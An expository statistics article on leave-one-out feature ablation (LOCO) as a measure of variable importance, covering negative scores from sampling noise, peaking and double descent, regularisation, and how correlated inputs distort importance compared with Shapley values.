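# Leave-one-out feature ablation as a measure of importance: sampling noise, correlated inputs and debiased partial effects

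## What leave-one-out feature ablation measures

Leave-one-out feature ablation measures how much a single input contributes to a predictive model. An analyst trains a model to predict an outcome from a set of inputs, trains it again without one of them, and takes the drop in predictive performance as the importance of the missing input. Machine-learning researchers call the inputs features, and statisticians call them covariates. In a medical data set, the inputs might be age, blood pressure and sex, and the outcome might be a later heart attack. The method does not require access to the inside of a model, so it applies unchanged to a linear regression, a random forest (an average over many decision trees) or a neural network.

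Statisticians call leave-one-out feature ablation LOCO, for "leave one covariate out". Lei, G'Sell and colleagues introduced the name in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2017; journal version 2018), which is mostly about prediction intervals. They wanted a measure of importance that would still be meaningful when the working model is wrong, so they defined it using prediction errors rather than the model's coefficients.

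### The procedure

For one input, the steps are these:

1. Divide the rows of data at random into a training part and a held-out part. Held-out data are rows that the model never sees during training.
2. Fit the full model, with all inputs, on the training part.
3. Delete the input's column and run the same training procedure on the same rows. The result is the reduced model.
4. Predict the outcome of every held-out row with both models and measure the errors.
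5. Subtract the full model's average error from the reduced model's. The difference is the ablation score.

The comparison uses held-out rows because a flexible model can partly memorise its training data, which makes its error on that data too low. The usual measure for a numerical outcome is squared error, the square of the gap between the predicted and actual values. Lei and colleagues used the absolute gap instead, and suggested taking the median over rows as a more stable alternative to the mean.

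Their own demonstration had 200 rows and 500 inputs, only five of which affected the outcome. On half of the rows they fitted the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. It kept 17 inputs: the five real ones and 12 irrelevant ones. They then dropped each of the 17 in turn, refitted the model, and compared errors with and without that input on the other half of the rows. The confidence intervals for the increase in error were well above zero for the five real inputs and around zero for the other 12, which showed that the model had selected those 12 but did not need them.

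"The same training procedure" in step 3 can mean either keeping the same settings, such as tree depth or penalty strength, or retuning them for each refit. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, tuned once on the full set of inputs and reused those settings in every refit to save computation. They point out that settings that suit the full model may not suit every reduced model. When they don't, part of the ablation score reflects bad settings rather than missing information.

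A single split has two further drawbacks: it evaluates the models on only some of the rows, and the result depends on which rows those are. K-fold cross-fitting removes the first drawback and reduces the second. The analyst randomly divides the rows into K parts of about equal size, called folds. For each fold, the analyst fits the full and reduced models on the other folds and computes the difference in error on that fold. The final score is the average of the K differences. Every row is used for evaluation once, always with models that were not fitted to it. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, recommend cross-fitting whenever machine-learning methods do the fitting, partly because their theoretical guarantees otherwise require a limit on how complex the fitted models may be, and flexible methods tend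 to break that limit. Cross-fitting does require more computation, and twenty inputs with five folds take 105 fits.

### The quantity behind the score

Suppose that an analyst had unlimited data and could find the best possible predictor. Under squared error that predictor is the conditional mean: the average outcome among all cases that share the same input values. Write Y for the outcome, X for the inputs, μ(X) for the conditional mean given all the inputs, and μ₋ⱼ(X) for the conditional mean given all of them except input j. Population importance is the loss in performance between these two ideal predictors, and Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, give it in equivalent forms:

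E[(μ(X) − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] = E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²] = Var(Y) × (R² − R²₋ⱼ)

Here E is the average over the population and Var(Y) is the variance of the outcome. R² is the share of that variance a predictor accounts for, which equals one minus the ratio of its mean squared error to Var(Y). The middle expression is the ablation score with ideal predictors in place of fitted ones. The left-hand expression is the average squared change in the ideal prediction when the input is removed, and it does not involve the outcome.

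The proof starts from the fact that the reduced predictor's error, Y − μ₋ⱼ(X), is the sum of the full predictor's error, Y − μ(X), and the gap μ(X) − μ₋ⱼ(X). Squaring this sum gives the two squares plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because, for any given input values, the gap is fixed and the full predictor's error has mean zero.

For example, let Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + noise, where X₁, X₂ and the noise are independent, each with mean zero and variance one. The variance of Y is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The ideal full predictor has mean squared error 1, so its R² is 5/6. Without X₁, the best prediction is X₂, which has mean squared error 5 and R² 1/6. Removing X₁ therefore raises the error by 4. This equals the mean square of 2X₁, the difference between the two predictions, and it also equals the drop in R² (4/6) multiplied by the variance of Y (6).

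The squaring in the identity removes the sign, so a score of 4 could come from an input that raises the outcome or from one that lowers it. An input that changes the spread of the outcome but not its average has zero importance under squared error, even if it helps forecast risk. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) constructs such a case and shows that cross-entropy, a loss that scores a whole predicted distribution, can detect the input's importance when the predictors are ideal.

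The scores also do not represent shares of a total. Suppose an outcome is 1 when two fair coins differ and 0 when they match. Both coins together predict the outcome perfectly, but one coin alone gives no information about it, so removing either coin removes all ability to predict the outcome. The outcome's variance is 1/4, so each coin has importance 1/4, and the two scores add up to twice the variance.

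### Refitting compared with shuffling

Other methods need less computation because they train only one model and then alter its inputs. Permutation importance, the best known of these, shuffles one column of the held-out data, so that each row receives another row's value, and records how much the unchanged model's error rises. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call the resulting measure "model reliance" and express it as a ratio, so a value of 2 means that the model's loss doubles when the input is shuffled. Masking also leaves the model unchanged, but replaces the input with a constant, often its mean.

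Shuffling an input measures how much one particular model uses it, while refitting measures how well the training procedure can do without it. The two can disagree. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, the outcome is pure noise with variance one, x₁ and x₂ are identical copies of an unrelated input, also with variance one, and the model predicts x₁ − x₂. Since the copies cancel, the model always predicts zero, which is the best possible prediction, and its mean squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ breaks the cancellation and raises the error to 3, so x₁ receives an importance of 2 although it is unrelated to the outcome. An ideal refit without x₁ still predicts zero, so the population importance of x₁ under refitting is zero.

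Something similar happens with models that are actually trained. In a simulation with 10,000 rows, Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model with interaction terms that reached an R² of 0.9966 on test data. Two of its inputs were near-copies of each other and unrelated to the outcome, but the fitted formula contained the terms 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. Shuffling scored both inputs as relevant, which is correct as a description of the formula, since it does respond to x₁, but wrong as a description of what helps to predict the outcome.

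Shuffling can also create unrealistic rows. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shuffled data set with retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. No training row resembled these, so the model has to extrapolate, and the rise in error partly measures how badly it does so. Conditional shuffling avoids much of this problem by drawing the replacement value from cases whose other inputs are similar. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives the formulas for both conditional shuffling and LOCO. Each method subtracts the full model's loss from a second loss, which conditional shuffling computes with the same model and LOCO computes with a new one.

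The main objection to refitting is that, as *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) puts it, retraining "yields an entirely different model", which makes the comparison doubtful. This objection is fair if the purpose is to audit a model already in use, because a reduced model may reach the same accuracy by relying on other inputs, which would reveal little about how the original makes its predictions. The objection is much weaker if the purpose is to decide whether an input is worth collecting, because the retrained model is then the one the analyst would use.

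### Three targets

An ablation score is a single number, but it can serve as an estimate of three different things.

| Target | What varies | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The models trained on these rows | Only the evaluation data | How much worse does this reduced model predict than this full model? |
| The training procedure at a given sample size | The training rows as well | How much does the procedure lose, on average over training samples of this size, without the input? |
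| The population | Nothing; no fitted model enters | How much does the best possible predictor lose without the input? |

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for importance measures, distinguishes model, learner and data-generating-process importance as targets. Model importance in this sense concerns one fixed model, which is the case shuffling addresses, whereas an ablation score always compares two models, even when the training rows stay fixed.

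In the lecture slides *LOCO*, Tibshirani (2018), one of the method's inventors, lists the gap between the first two targets as the ugly part of the method. The original confidence intervals are for the models fitted on one particular half of the data, but most users want to know about the algorithm run on samples of that size. Even in simple settings, an interval for the fitted pair may not be centred on the value for the algorithm. Averaging over many splits does not obviously help, because each split has a different pair of models and therefore a different true value. Tibshirani also notes that results depend on the choice of algorithm and the ratio of training to test data.

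The gap between a fitted procedure's ablation score and the population importance can be larger still. Suppose the outcome is the square of an input plus noise, and the input follows a standard normal distribution. The population importance is 2, the variance of the squared input. But the best-fitting straight line is flat, so a linear regression loses essentially no accuracy when the input is removed, and its ablation score stays near zero however many rows the analyst collects. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen split the total discrepancy into model error and estimation error. Model error is the difference between the population importance and the importance the fitted models would show on unlimited evaluation data. Estimation error comes from evaluating on a finite sample, and it is the only part that more evaluation rows reduce. Under squared-error loss, model error vanishes if both the full and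 the reduced model converge to their conditional means.

### Two uses

In the more familiar use, the analyst retrains the model under study itself. For example, the models in the health study *Inclusion of a multi-ancestry polygenic risk score* predict which patients will gain at least 10% of their body weight. The study measures performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who gained the weight above one who did not. Leaving out age at the start of the study lowered AUC by about 0.06, and leaving out a genetic risk score lowered it by 0.02. Those figures are directly relevant to whether a clinic should pay for the genetic test.

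The other use is for a system that the analyst cannot or does not want to retrain. The analyst records the system's behaviour on many cases, describes each case by a list of features, and fits a second model that predicts the behaviour from those features. The behaviour might be whether a language model refuses a request, or the score that an automated judge gives an essay, and the features might include topic, length and tone. Ablation then removes a feature from the second model and leaves the system unchanged.

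Fisher and colleagues did something similar with COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They fitted flexible models to predict the COMPAS score from criminal records and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not its dominant predictors. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction using automated machine learning* fitted a random forest to another model's predictions to rank 473 variables. Both studies scrambled inputs, whereas an ablation would refit the model without them, but the reason for fitting a second model is the same.

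The conditional mean here is the system's average behaviour among cases with the same description, and population importance is how much a feature adds to predicting that behaviour across the cases in the sample. This measure is limited because a feature can predict refusals without influencing them, if it occurs alongside something that does influence them but is missing from the description. Fisher and colleagues had to assume that their class of models contained at least one good predictor of the COMPAS score that relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS itself did, because good predictions alone do not establish this.

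### Two senses of monotonicity

Readers of an ablation table, which ranks the inputs from highest to lowest score, tend to assume two properties, either of which can be called "monotonicity". One is monotonicity in the feature set, which means that removing an input never improves prediction, so importance is never negative. Williamson and colleagues note that population importance has this property by construction, because the best predictor with all the inputs need not use every one, and so cannot do worse than the best predictor without one of them. This argument does not apply to fitted models, which are not the best possible predictors.

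Order agreement means that an input with a stronger partial effect on the outcome gets a higher score. The partial effect is how much the expected outcome changes with that input while the others stay fixed. Anyone who reads the top row of the table as the feature that matters most is assuming order agreement, which the absence of negative scores does not guarantee. Order agreement can fail even with ideal predictors, because the score also depends on how well the remaining inputs can replace the missing one.

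## Why removing an input can appear to improve a model

A negative ablation score means that the model predicted held-out rows better without an input than with it. This is common with fitted models, although it cannot happen with ideal predictors. Chance variation in a single sample is not the only cause, because an input with a real but weak effect can have a negative score even on average over many samples.

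### Ideal predictors

Take the set of all prediction rules that an analyst could apply to the full list of inputs, and call it F. Some of the rules in F ignore input j, meaning that their prediction stays the same whatever value input j takes. Call this subset F₋ⱼ. Williamson and colleagues define the ideal full predictor as the best rule in F, and the ideal reduced predictor as the best rule in F₋ⱼ. Let V(f) be the performance of rule f in the population, with higher values better. Then

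max V(f) over F ≥ max V(f) over F₋ⱼ

because every rule in F₋ⱼ also belongs to F. Population importance is the left side minus the right side, so it is at least zero. The argument does not depend on how the inputs relate to each other or to the outcome. It works for R², classification accuracy and AUC alike, and for the removal of several inputs at once.

For classification with yes-or-no inputs, *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012) makes the stronger point that the error cannot rise for any combination of input values. Suppose 50 cases share the same input values, and 30 are from class A and 20 from class B. The best guess is A, which makes 20 errors. Suppose a new input splits these cases into one group with 25 A and 5 B and another with 5 A and 15 B. Guessing the larger class in each group makes 5 + 5 = 10 errors. No split can raise the number of errors above 20, because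 guessing A in both groups would still make 20.

The general proof depends on three conditions. The first is that each predictor must be the best in its set, which fitted models are not. The other two concern the set of rules and the measure of performance, and can fail even with unlimited data.

Removing input j can reduce the lowest achievable error if the full set of rules does not include the rules that ignore j. Suppose that the outcome equals X₁ exactly, and that X₁ and X₂ are independent, each with mean zero and variance one. If all inputs must have equal weight, the only rules allowed are of the form w(X₁ + X₂). The best choice is w = 1/2, with a mean squared error of 1/2. Without X₂, the rule becomes wX₁, and w = 1 gives zero error, so X₂ has an importance of −1/2. Linear regression avoids this problem because it can set a coefficient to zero.

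The analyst must also train and score the predictors with the same error measure. Suppose the input is a fair coin flip. After heads, the outcome is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. After tails, it is −10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The best prediction under squared error is 1 after heads, −1 after tails, and 0 without the coin. Removing the coin raises the mean squared error from 9 to 10, as the proof implies, but lowers the mean absolute error from 1.8 to 1. An analyst who trains with squared error and scores with absolute error would therefore see a useful input appear harmful, however large the sample.

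### Excess error in fitted models

A fitted model's excess error is the amount by which its expected error on new cases exceeds that of the corresponding ideal predictor. Each model's expected error is the ideal error plus the excess, so subtracting one model's from the other's gives, on average over training samples:

expected ablation score = population importance + reduced model's excess error − full model's excess error

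The expected score is negative when the full model's excess error exceeds the reduced model's by more than the population importance. The full model usually has more excess error because it must estimate more from the same rows.

Under squared error, the excess is the average squared gap between the fitted and ideal predictions, so halving the typical gap cuts the excess to a quarter. Williamson and colleagues assume a similar quadratic bound for other performance measures. Negative expected scores therefore fade as the training sample grows, provided the fitted models approach the ideal ones.

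Least squares makes it possible to calculate all three terms exactly. Suppose that the outcome is a linear combination of p independent standard normal inputs plus normal noise with variance s², and that the analyst fits a linear regression without an intercept to n rows. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the expected test error for this setting, and credit the case with fewer inputs than rows to a 1983 paper by Breiman and Freedman. Each fitted coefficient varies around its true value with variance s²/(n − p − 1). Since the inputs are independent and have variance one, the errors in the p coefficients simply add up, and the excess error is ps²/(n − p − 1). Adding the noise itself gives

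full model's expected test error = s² + ps²/(n − p − 1) = s²(n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

for p up to n − 2.

Now drop an input whose population importance is d. The reduced model has one coefficient fewer to estimate, but the missing input's contribution becomes part of the noise, whose variance rises from s² to s² + d. The reduced model's expected test error is therefore (s² + d)(n − 1)/(n − p). Subtracting the full model's error shows that the expected ablation score is negative when

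d < s²/(n − p − 1)

The right-hand side is also the sampling variance of one fitted coefficient. The threshold stays the same if the normally distributed inputs are correlated, because least squares makes the same predictions after any invertible linear transformation of the inputs.

With 100 rows, 20 inputs and a noise variance of 1, the threshold is 1/79, or 0.0127. A useless input, with d = 0, has an expected score of 99/80 − 99/79 = −0.0157. Both figures grow quickly as the number of inputs approaches the number of rows:

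| Inputs (100 training rows, noise variance 1) | Full model's expected test error | Importance below which removal helps on average | Expected score of a useless input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.0106 | −0.011 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 0.0127 | −0.016 |
| 50 | 2.02 | 0.0204 | −0.040 |
| 80 | 5.21 | 0.0526 | −0.261 |
| 90 | 11.00 | 0.1111 | −1.100 |

In the case with 20 inputs, an input with a population importance of 0.01 has a real effect but an expected score of −0.003. Scores for strong inputs are biased upward. An input with an importance of 1 has an expected score of 1.22, because the reduced model has more noise and so estimates its remaining coefficients less accurately. The expected score understates population importance below about 0.066 and overstates it above. It still rises steadily with population importance, d, so both rank the inputs in the same order. Negative scores in this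 setting therefore don't mean that the ranking is wrong on average, although the scores from any single sample also vary randomly around these expectations.

Two practical details raise the threshold. First, n counts only the training rows, so five-fold cross-fitting on 100 rows trains each model on 80 of them, and the threshold with 20 inputs rises from 0.0127 to 0.0169. Second, some inputs occupy several columns. A categorical input, such as country or topic, usually gets one column for each category. Removing k columns together lowers expected error whenever their joint importance is below ks²/(n − p − 1). This formula is exact for normal inputs and only a rough guide for category columns, but it explains why an input with 30 categories can easily have a negative score even if it carries some information.

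A negative expected score means that the analyst would predict better without the input when using this training procedure on samples of this size. The input may still carry information about the outcome. The amount of that information cannot be negative, so the score is not a correct measure of it.

### The peaking phenomenon

Researchers in pattern recognition studied the same effect in the 1960s and 1970s and called it peaking. With a fixed number of training cases, a classifier's accuracy first rises and then falls as the analyst adds inputs.

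Hughes's 1968 paper (reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977) considers two classes and a measurement with a limited number of possible values. For each value, the classifier picks the class that produced it more often in the training data. Hughes averaged the accuracy over all possible pairs of probability distributions, treating them as equally likely. With equally common classes, a classifier that knew the true probabilities would have an average accuracy that rose steadily towards 75% as the number of values grew. With probabilities estimated from data, accuracy peaked at 8 values for 100 training cases (71.6%), at 17 values for 500 cases (73.5%) and at 23 values for 1,000 cases (73.9%). Beyond the peak, more of the values had few or no training cases, so the classifier had little basis for choosing a class. When one class made up 80% of cases, too many values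 made the classifier less accurate than always guessing the common class.

Hughes counted values rather than inputs, but each yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations. Four such inputs have 16 combinations and ten have 1,024, so by Hughes's figures, 1,000 training cases would support only four or five inputs.

However, the comparison with adding inputs is flawed. *Hughes phenomenon*, an article on the pattern-recognition website 37steps, explains Van Campenhout's 1978 objection to it. Adding an input to a real problem leaves the relationship between the outcome and the existing inputs unchanged. Under Hughes's assumption that all distributions are equally likely, that relationship changes whenever the number of values increases, so each point on the curve refers to a different collection of problems. Hughes's model does not explain the peaking that does occur in practice.

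Duin (1978), in *On the Accuracy of Statistical Pattern Recognizers*, attributed peaking to bad features and bad estimators. Duin distinguished the expected error in one problem, averaged over training samples, from the mean error over a family of problems, and showed that the mean error does not peak with the right estimators. Much as in the population proof, an estimator that makes the best use of the data, given how common each kind of problem is in the family, can ignore an additional input, so the input cannot make it worse on average. In practice nobody knows the family that precisely, and Duin concluded that good results from a finite sample are hardly possible without some prior knowledge of the features.

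Trunk published a clearer example in 1979, which 37steps' *Trunk's example* describes. The inputs are independent, each has variance one within both classes, and the class means differ on every input, but the difference shrinks from one input to the next. Every input therefore has positive population importance. A classifier must estimate the means from the training data, and for later inputs the estimation error outweighs the small difference between the classes. In simulations with 25 training cases per class, 37steps found that each of three classifiers became less accurate after a certain number of inputs. The simplest, which assigns each case to the class with the nearest mean, beat the other two at every number of inputs because it estimated only the means, which were all that distinguished the classes.

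The size of the effect depends on the order in which the analyst adds the inputs. The systematic peak disappeared when 37steps added them in random order or ranked them by how well each performed alone in the data. It concluded that sharp peaks are easy to construct but may be much weaker in practice. An ablation score does not depend on this order, because it always compares the full list of inputs with the list minus one. For the same reason, it cannot show how much accuracy would improve if the analyst removed all the weak inputs together.

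Peaking also causes problems for methods that search for the best subset of inputs. Branch and bound, for example, starts from the full list and removes inputs step by step. It avoids trying every subset by assuming that removing an input never improves the score. Suppose it is looking for the best three inputs and has already found three that score 0.80. If another branch still has six inputs and scores only 0.78, the search skips all 20 three-input subsets of those six, because none of them should exceed 0.78. The assumption holds for population performance, but dropping three noisy inputs could raise held-out performance to 0.82, and the search would then have discarded the best subset without testing it.

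### When inputs outnumber rows

The least-squares table above stops before the number of inputs reaches the number of rows. Near that point the expected test error becomes infinite, and beyond it the error falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent because in many models the error falls, rises to a peak, and then falls a second time. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) lists linear regression, kernel methods and neural networks among the models that show it.

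With more inputs than rows, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly, and Belkin and colleagues choose the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. One of their examples has 40 rows and 100 independent inputs, with true coefficients whose squares add up to 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. If the analyst adds inputs in random order, their formula gives an expected test error of 1.04 with no inputs, 3.2 with 30, infinity with 39 to 41, 1.57 with 60, and 0.67 with all 100. The best model therefore uses every input. If the analyst instead knows which inputs are strongest and adds them in that order, the error reaches its minimum at or before 40 inputs.

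Because of double descent, the bias in an ablation score can be positive or negative. With 40 training rows, a noise variance of 1, and true coefficients whose squares add up to 1, the formula of Belkin and colleagues gives an irrelevant input an expected score of −0.43 if it is one of 30 inputs and +0.54 if it is one of 50. In the second case the irrelevant column improves the model, because with 50 columns instead of 49 the model can fit the noise in the training rows with smaller coefficients, which add less error on new rows. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) describes a method that uses this effect deliberately, adding inputs made of pure noise to move a linear classifier away from its error peak.

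The same review distinguishes a peak in error as inputs are added from a peak as training rows are added, where more data temporarily makes predictions worse. Both matter for ablation, because it removes an input and the number of folds determines the number of training rows. With 60 rows and 50 inputs, two folds leave 30 rows for training and ten folds leave 54. Under the assumptions of the previous example, an irrelevant input has an expected score of about +0.08 with two folds and −4.4 with ten.

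The position of the peak is not always predictable either. *Multiple Descent* (2020) calculates the error of linear regression exactly and proves that the error curve can rise and fall several times, with a shape that depends on which inputs are chosen. These effects matter for small samples with many inputs and for models that fit their training data perfectly. They are negligible with 20 inputs and 10,000 rows, where the least-squares threshold is about 0.0001 times the noise variance.

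### What regularisation changes

Regularisation limits excess error by pulling the fitted coefficients towards zero. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. Belkin and colleagues cite a result by Hastie and co-authors that the double-descent shape disappears with the best possible ridge penalty.

The effect on ablation scores is easiest to see for a single coefficient. Suppose that an independent input with variance one has the true coefficient β, that its unpenalised estimate has sampling variance v, and that regularisation multiplies the estimate by a factor c between 0 and 1. Keeping the input adds an average squared error of (1 − c)²β² + c²v, where the first term comes from shrinking a real effect and the second from noise in the estimate. Dropping the input adds β². Leaving aside small changes in the other coefficients, dropping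 the input is better when

β² < v × c/(2 − c)

With no regularisation, c is 1 and the threshold is v, as for least squares. With c = 1/2, the threshold falls to v/3, and the error added by keeping a useless input falls from v to v/4. If the analyst could choose the best factor for this input, β²/(β² + v), keeping the input would never be worse than dropping it. This agrees with Duin's finding that the right estimators remove the peak.

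But the best factor depends on β, which the analyst does not know, and ridge regression applies one penalty to all the inputs, so it tends to shrink weak inputs too little and strong inputs too much. When 37steps reduced the weight of the weaker inputs in the simulation of Trunk's example, the peak disappeared and the final accuracy improved, but this required knowing which inputs were weak. Regularisation makes negative expected scores smaller and less frequent without ruling them out.

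With the lasso, some ablation scores are exactly zero. If the full model gives an input a coefficient of zero, refitting without that input at the same penalty leaves the predictions unchanged. Such a zero means the lasso did not use the input in this sample, but the input's population importance may still be positive.

### What a non-zero score proves

An input is conditionally independent of the outcome if learning its value would not change the probabilities of the possible outcomes for someone who already knows all the other inputs. In that case, the ideal predictors with and without the input are the same, and its population importance is zero. A non-zero population importance therefore proves conditional dependence, a result that Ewald and colleagues state for ideal predictors under squared error and cross-entropy.

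They also prove the converse for cross-entropy: if an input's population importance is zero, the input is conditionally independent of the outcome given the other inputs. This is because the loss in performance under cross-entropy equals the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information an input adds about the outcome beyond the other inputs and is zero only under conditional independence.

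Zero importance under squared error does not generally prove that the outcome is conditionally independent of the input given the other inputs, because an input that changes only the spread of the outcome also has zero importance. It does prove this for a yes-or-no outcome coded as 0 or 1, because the conditional mean is then the probability of a 1, which determines the whole distribution.

Classification accuracy does not have this property even for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a new input splits the earlier group of 30 cases from class A and 20 from class B into 20 A and 18 B on one side and 10 A and 2 B on the other. The share of class A is 53% on one side and 83% on the other, so the input is informative. But the best guess is A on both sides, so there are still 20 errors. An analyst who uses accuracy to study whether a language model refuses a request could miss features that change the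 probability of refusal without moving it past one half.

All these results are about ideal predictors, so they can establish less about an ordinary ablation table. Ewald and colleagues analyse 731 observations of daily bike rentals with a random forest that has an R² of 0.90 on test data. They conclude from the non-zero ablation scores that at least six inputs, including season, temperature and wind speed, are conditionally associated with the number of rentals. This is plausible, but it does not follow from the theorem alone, because a random forest fitted to a few hundred rows is not an ideal predictor. They acknowledge that estimates are harder to interpret. An irrelevant input can have a positive score on average, as the case with 50 inputs and 40 rows showed. A positive score is therefore good evidence of conditional dependence only if it is larger than differences in excess error and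 sampling noise could plausibly produce.

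## Why correlated inputs hide important features

Even with ideal predictors, an input with a large effect can have an ablation score close to zero if the other inputs contain most of the same information. Suppose an automated judge grades essays by length, and an analyst's features include both word count and character count. Dropping either count barely affects prediction because the other remains, so both get low scores even though length determines the grade.

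### The formula for a linear outcome

Suppose that the conditional mean is a weighted sum of the inputs, μ(X) = β₁X₁ + … + βₚXₚ. The coefficient βⱼ is then the partial effect of input j. Write νⱼ for the best prediction of Xⱼ from all the other inputs. Without Xⱼ, the ideal predictor keeps every other term and puts νⱼ in place of the missing value, so

μ(X) − μ₋ⱼ(X) = βⱼ(Xⱼ − νⱼ)

Population importance is the mean square of this difference:

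population importance = βⱼ² × E[(Xⱼ − νⱼ)²]

The second factor is the input's unique variation, the variance left after predicting the input from all the others. Verdinelli and Wasserman call βⱼ² the intrinsic importance and call the effect of the second factor "correlation distortion".

If an input has variance one and is linearly related to only one other input, with correlation ρ, its unique variation is 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.5 therefore lowers the score by 25%, 0.9 by 81% and 0.99 by about 98%.

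Pairwise correlations do not always reveal the problem. If one input is the sum of ten independent inputs with equal variances, its correlation with each of them is only 0.32, but together they determine it exactly, so it has no unique variation. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) gives an example with just two inputs, U and U², which are uncorrelated because U is symmetric around zero. If the outcome depends only on U², removing U² does not increase prediction error because U determines it, and removing U does not increase the error because U has no effect of its own. Both scores are zero, although the two inputs together may predict the outcome perfectly.

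When the conditional mean is not linear, population importance equals the average variance of the ideal prediction among cases that share the same values of all the other inputs. Dependence between inputs can then raise population importance as well as lower it. Suppose the outcome is XZ plus noise, where Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. X is always 0 when Z is 0, and has mean zero and variance 2 when Z is 1. X therefore varies only when Z is 1, which is also the only time it affects the outcome, and its population importance is 1. If X had the same overall distribution but were independent of Z, its importance would be 1/2.

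### An important input with a low score

Suppose the outcome is 2A + C + noise, where the inputs A, B and C and the noise are all normal with mean zero and variance one. B has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.95 with A, and C is independent of both. The part of A's variance that B doesn't explain is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so removing A raises the mean squared error by 4 × 0.0975 = 0.39.

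| Inputs removed | Ideal predictor's mean squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | – |
| A | 1.39 | 0.39 |
| B | 1.00 | 0 |
| C | 2.00 | 1 |
| A and B | 5.00 | 4 |

C gets the highest score of the three inputs, although A has twice C's effect. Order agreement therefore fails, as it does whenever the correlation between A and B is above 0.87. Monotonicity in the feature set still holds, because removing features never lowers the error.

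Replacing refitting with conditional shuffling does not help. Du and colleagues prove that, under squared error, conditional shuffling raises the error by exactly twice the population importance. The rise would be 0.78 for A and 2 for C.

### Correlation in small samples

Removing a useful input is also more likely to improve a fitted model when the input has little unique variation. With 100 training rows, 20 inputs and a noise variance of 1, removing an input from a least-squares model helps on average if the input's population importance is below 0.0127. An input with a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 0.3 has a population importance of 0.09 and an expected score of +0.096 if it is independent of the others. If it has a correlation of 0.95 with one other input, its population importance falls to 0.0088 and its expected score to −0.005.

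The coefficient is 0.3 in both cases, so the partial effect is the same, but the model estimates it less accurately when the input is correlated with others. The standard error is about 0.11 for the independent input and about 0.36 for the correlated one, so in the correlated case it is larger than the coefficient. The expected score becomes positive at 135 training rows for the correlated input, compared with 33 for the independent one.

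### Shapley values

The best-known proposal for handling correlated inputs is the Shapley value, which Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953 to divide what a team produces among its members. To apply it to prediction, an analyst adds the inputs to the model one at a time in some order and records how much each one lowers the error. An input's Shapley value is its average reduction over all possible orders. Each reduction is the input's population importance within a smaller model, so the Shapley value is a weighted average of ablation scores over all subsets of the other inputs.

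For example, A enters before B in half of the orders, where it lowers the error by 4. In the other half, it enters after B and lowers the error by 0.39. The Shapley value of A is the average of these two reductions, 2.195. B lowers the error by 3.61 when it enters before A and by nothing when it enters after A, so its Shapley value is 1.805. C lowers the error by 1 in every order, so its Shapley value is 1.

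In *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, Owen and Prieur (2016) argue for the Shapley value because it is never negative, sums across inputs to the variance they explain, and is equal for interchangeable inputs. Their most extreme example is an outcome of 1,000,000X₁ + X₂, where X₁ is always a million times X₂. The two inputs have equal Shapley values despite their very different coefficients. Owen and Prieur consider this reasonable because the outcome is a function of either input alone. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) also recommends Shapley values because they account for both interactions and correlations.

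But B, which has no effect, has a Shapley value of 1.805 and ranks above C, which does have an effect. Shapley values therefore fix one failure of order agreement but introduce another. Owen and Prieur knew that an input with a coefficient of zero can have a positive Shapley value, and derived the formula for it.

Verdinelli and Wasserman use four cases to argue that Shapley values do not solve the problem of correlation. The outcome is βX₁ + γX₂ + … + γX_d + noise, where X₁ is the input of interest and each input has variance one.

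| Case | Coefficients | Inputs | Population importance of X₁ | Shapley value of X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β ≠ 0, γ = 0 | Independent | β² | β² |
| 2 | β ≠ 0, γ = 0 | Identical | 0 | β²/d |
| 3 | β = 0, γ ≠ 0 | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | β = 0, γ ≠ 0 | Identical | 0 | (d − 1)²γ²/d |

In case 2, the only input with an effect has a Shapley value close to zero if d is large. In case 4, an input with no effect can have a large Shapley value.

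The preprint gives the last value as γ²d², which cannot be right. Identical inputs have equal Shapley values, and these must add up to the variance that the inputs explain, (d − 1)²γ², so each value is (d − 1)²γ²/d. With ten inputs and γ = 1, the total is 81 and each input's share is 8.1, but the preprint's formula would give each input 100. The preprint's general formula for interchangeable inputs also leads to the equal split. The error does not affect the argument, since the corrected value still grows with the number of inputs.

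However, Cases 2 and 4 are less damaging than they look. If β = (d − 1)γ, they produce the same data because all the inputs are identical, so no method could tell from the data which copy has the effect. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept this and conclude that the importance of X₁ cannot be estimated. A and B are a better test, because enough data would show that B has no effect.

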